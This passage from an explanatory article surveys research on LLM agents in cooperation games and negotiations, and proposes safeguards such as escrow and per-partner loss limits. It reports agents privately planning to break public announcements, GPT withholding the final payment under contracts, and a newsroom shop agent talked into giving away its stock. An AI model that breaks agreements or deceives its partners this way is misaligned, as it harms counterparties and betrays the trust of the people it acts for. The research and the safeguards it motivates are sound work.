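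The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned more.

| | All six models equally common | After simulated switching |
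|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with records of partners' partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediation worked better than repetition in the mixed population, but the difference nearly disappeared once the weaker models declined. Reputation did badly throughout. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

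The agents did not always share the gains from contracts evenly. The version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% of the full-cooperation payoff. Claude averaged 56%, though that figure is uncertain, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice under contracts. A binding contract protects an agent from broken promises, but the agent can still agree to bad terms.

### When nobody enforces the contract

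In those games the payments happened automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) studied contracts that the agents had to carry out themselves. A customer and a caterer alternated between payment weeks and delivery weeks for eleven weeks. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles against programmed partners, under 180 prepared contracts.

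When the partner broke the contract first, the agents then broke it too in 89.5% to 100% of games, depending on the model and role, but some reacted slowly. Against a customer who never paid, Claude lost 19.6 units of profit on average as a supplier and Gemini lost 11.4, while GPT lost nothing. For comparison, a programmed supplier that kept its contracts earned about 49 from a reliable customer.

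Despite this readiness to reciprocate, the agents were the first to break the contract in 16% to 90% of games against a partner that would have kept to it as long as they did. The rate was highest for GPT as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. The supplier could not punish this because it had no later delivery to withhold. GPT earned 366 on average in this role, compared with 344 for a customer that kept its word.

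The behaviour continued when the terms were easy to meet, so difficult contracts do not explain it. Sajja and Zimmermann reduced the rate of unprovoked violations to between 2.8% and 13.1% by forbidding them or by telling the agents that the parties would deal again. This also reduced the agents' earnings, and as suppliers they earned much less than the programmed supplier. A supplier can't assume that a customer's developer will add an instruction that makes the customer's agent less profitable.

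### Believing announcements

An agent can also lose by believing what others say they will do. Shi and colleagues put GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 into groups of five for ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement, and then chose its move.

In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, they had privately planned more than 90% of the breaks. How often agents broke announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT broke 97% of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill and 15% in a game that rewarded coordinated effort. Some broken announcements hurt no one. In groups made up only of Llama agents, the agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then chose the cheap one, which benefited the whole table.

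Some agents were exploited when different models played together. In the restaurant game, each diner gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. Five Llama agents playing together averaged 2.99 points. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 among four GPT agents, who averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62. The Llama agent acted as if the others' announcements were promises, and ordered the cheap meal while they ordered the expensive one. It lost more when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

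### When a long record prevents recovery

Human players often excuse a first defection, but a language model can reread every past defection before each move. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play one another for up to 500 rounds in four games, and varied how many past rounds they could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models saw more past rounds. The smaller of two open GPT models cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, and in 21% when it could see eighty. A longer record doesn't always reduce cooperation, since five of the seven models cooperated fully in that game at both lengths.

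Liu and colleagues tested whether the length or the content of the game history caused the decline in cooperation. In a trust game, they kept eighty rounds visible but replaced all except the latest two with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, which shows that the content caused the decline. Falsifying an agent's memory would be a bad remedy, however, because the agent could no longer recognise a persistent defector.

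Liu and colleagues also trained one model, Mistral 7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. With eighty rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. These figures come from games between copies, where ALLC would do just as well, so they don't show whether the trained model can still resist exploitation.

### Which strategies spread

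If users keep whichever agents earn the most, aggressive ones might take over. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Gemini models. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in response to three styles of prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of twelve agents, in which successful agents were more likely to replace others, until only aggressive, only cooperative or only neutral agents remained.

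When the three attitudes started out equally common and nobody made mistakes, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Neutral agents narrowly led in the other two. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and 10% of moves went wrong, aggressive agents would have won 67% of the time by chance. They actually won between 52% and 77% of the time, and beat the 67% figure in only three of the twelve combinations.

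Aggressive strategies improved when the models criticised and rewrote their own work. Claude's went from earning 61% of what its cooperative strategies earned to 91%. Cooperation may therefore have won partly because the models were bad at writing exploitative strategies. *Not a Monolith* (2026) raises a related objection to studies like this one, in which each provider's own model turns its strategies into code. A strategy may fail because it is badly coded, so comparisons between providers mix a model's willingness to cooperate with its coding skill. Zúñiga Bolívar also notes that Richard Willis and colleagues, who designed the original test, later simulated hundreds of agents and found that newer models made outcomes worse, a difference nobody has yet explained.

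### Being talked out of money

Agents that handle real goods can lose money without meeting a defector. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI agent that ran a shop in their newsroom into giving away its stock. The agent accepted terms that no sensible shopkeeper would, but the reporters broke no agreement, so TFT would have had nothing to retaliate against.

The same weakness appears in milder form when agents negotiate. In Sajja and Zimmermann's study, the models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left a party worse off than no deal would have. Results were worst when prices and losses were hard to predict. Because honoring such a contract means taking the loss, the safeguard has to apply before the agent agrees. It could be, for example, a minimum price set in ordinary software that the agent cannot change, or a requirement that a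 person approve any gift.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to sell, their prices and their negotiating style, and an agent then traded for each of them on Slack. Two of the four parallel markets used only Opus, and two mixed it with Haiku, a smaller and less capable model. NDTV reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in a week, from more than 500 listed items. The owners then met to exchange their belongings. The experiment shows that agents can complete many small trades, but it is weak evidence about cheating, because colleagues who meet face to face already have good reason to be honest.

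### How well games predict deployment

Nearly all these results come from toy games in which the agents knew the rules and payoffs exactly. Their behaviour changed greatly from one game to the next or after one added sentence. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that this is partly because it appears so often in their training data. Shi and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate how often deployed systems deceive.

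The catering study partly addresses this. Its agents bargained in ordinary language and dealt with spoiled food and changing prices, and they behaved similarly when the business was hotel cleaning or computer hosting. But it was still a simulation, and the agents were instructed to maximise profit.

The objection is a good reason to doubt the measured rates, since an agent that breaks 90% of simulated contracts may break far fewer real ones, or none if its operator forbids it. But it is a weaker reason to dismiss the weaknesses these tests find. If a simple program can exploit an agent in a game with explicit rules, people with money at stake may well find a way to do the same. A good score is weaker evidence that an agent is robust than a bad score is that it can be exploited, because real exploiters can keep trying things that the test left out.

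### Safeguards for deployed agents

Llama's results in the restaurant game are the clearest reason to test agents against exploiters as well as copies of themselves. A developer who tested only the group of five Llama agents would have recorded a nearly perfect score. The test partners should include one that always defects, one that makes false announcements, and one that cooperates until the final payment. A reliable partner is also needed, because many agents that defend themselves well also cheat. The developer should run these tests with the exact instructions the agent will have when deployed, because a few words can turn a conditional cooperator into ALLC or ALLD.

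Claude's losses to the customer who never paid suggest limiting how much any one partner can owe. If a supplier splits a $100 order into ten equal deliveries and sends each only after receiving payment for the previous one, a customer who disappears can take at most $10 worth of goods without paying. Ordinary software can enforce the limit even if the agent is slow to notice the defection or the customer talks the agent into making an exception.

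A limit on how much an agent can lose to each partner works only if the agent can tell when several accounts belong to the same person. If the limit is $10, someone who opens fifty accounts can take $500. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, models cooperated much better with a partner they kept meeting than with a series of strangers whose records they could read. Verifying who owns each account lets an agent treat all its dealings with one owner as a single relationship. Where verification is impossible, the agent needs a combined limit for all unverified partners.

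Escrow prevents a customer from withholding the last payment. Verified identity isn't enough, since GPT often withheld that payment even though its supplier knew exactly who it was. With escrow, the customer gives the money to a third party before delivery, and the third party pays the supplier when the goods arrive or returns the money if they don't. Somebody still has to decide whether the goods arrived and were acceptable, so escrow works best when delivery is easy to check.

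Finally, an agent needs a way to resume cooperation after a mistake, or old defections may keep it retaliating, as happened in the memory experiments. One solution is to base retaliation on the last few rounds while a separate program counts every unprovoked defection. Suppose the program ends the relationship at the sixth such defection in 100 rounds. An honest partner whose moves go wrong 1% of the time would reach that limit in fewer than one in a thousand 100-round periods. A partner who deliberately defects every tenth round would reach the limit in round 60.
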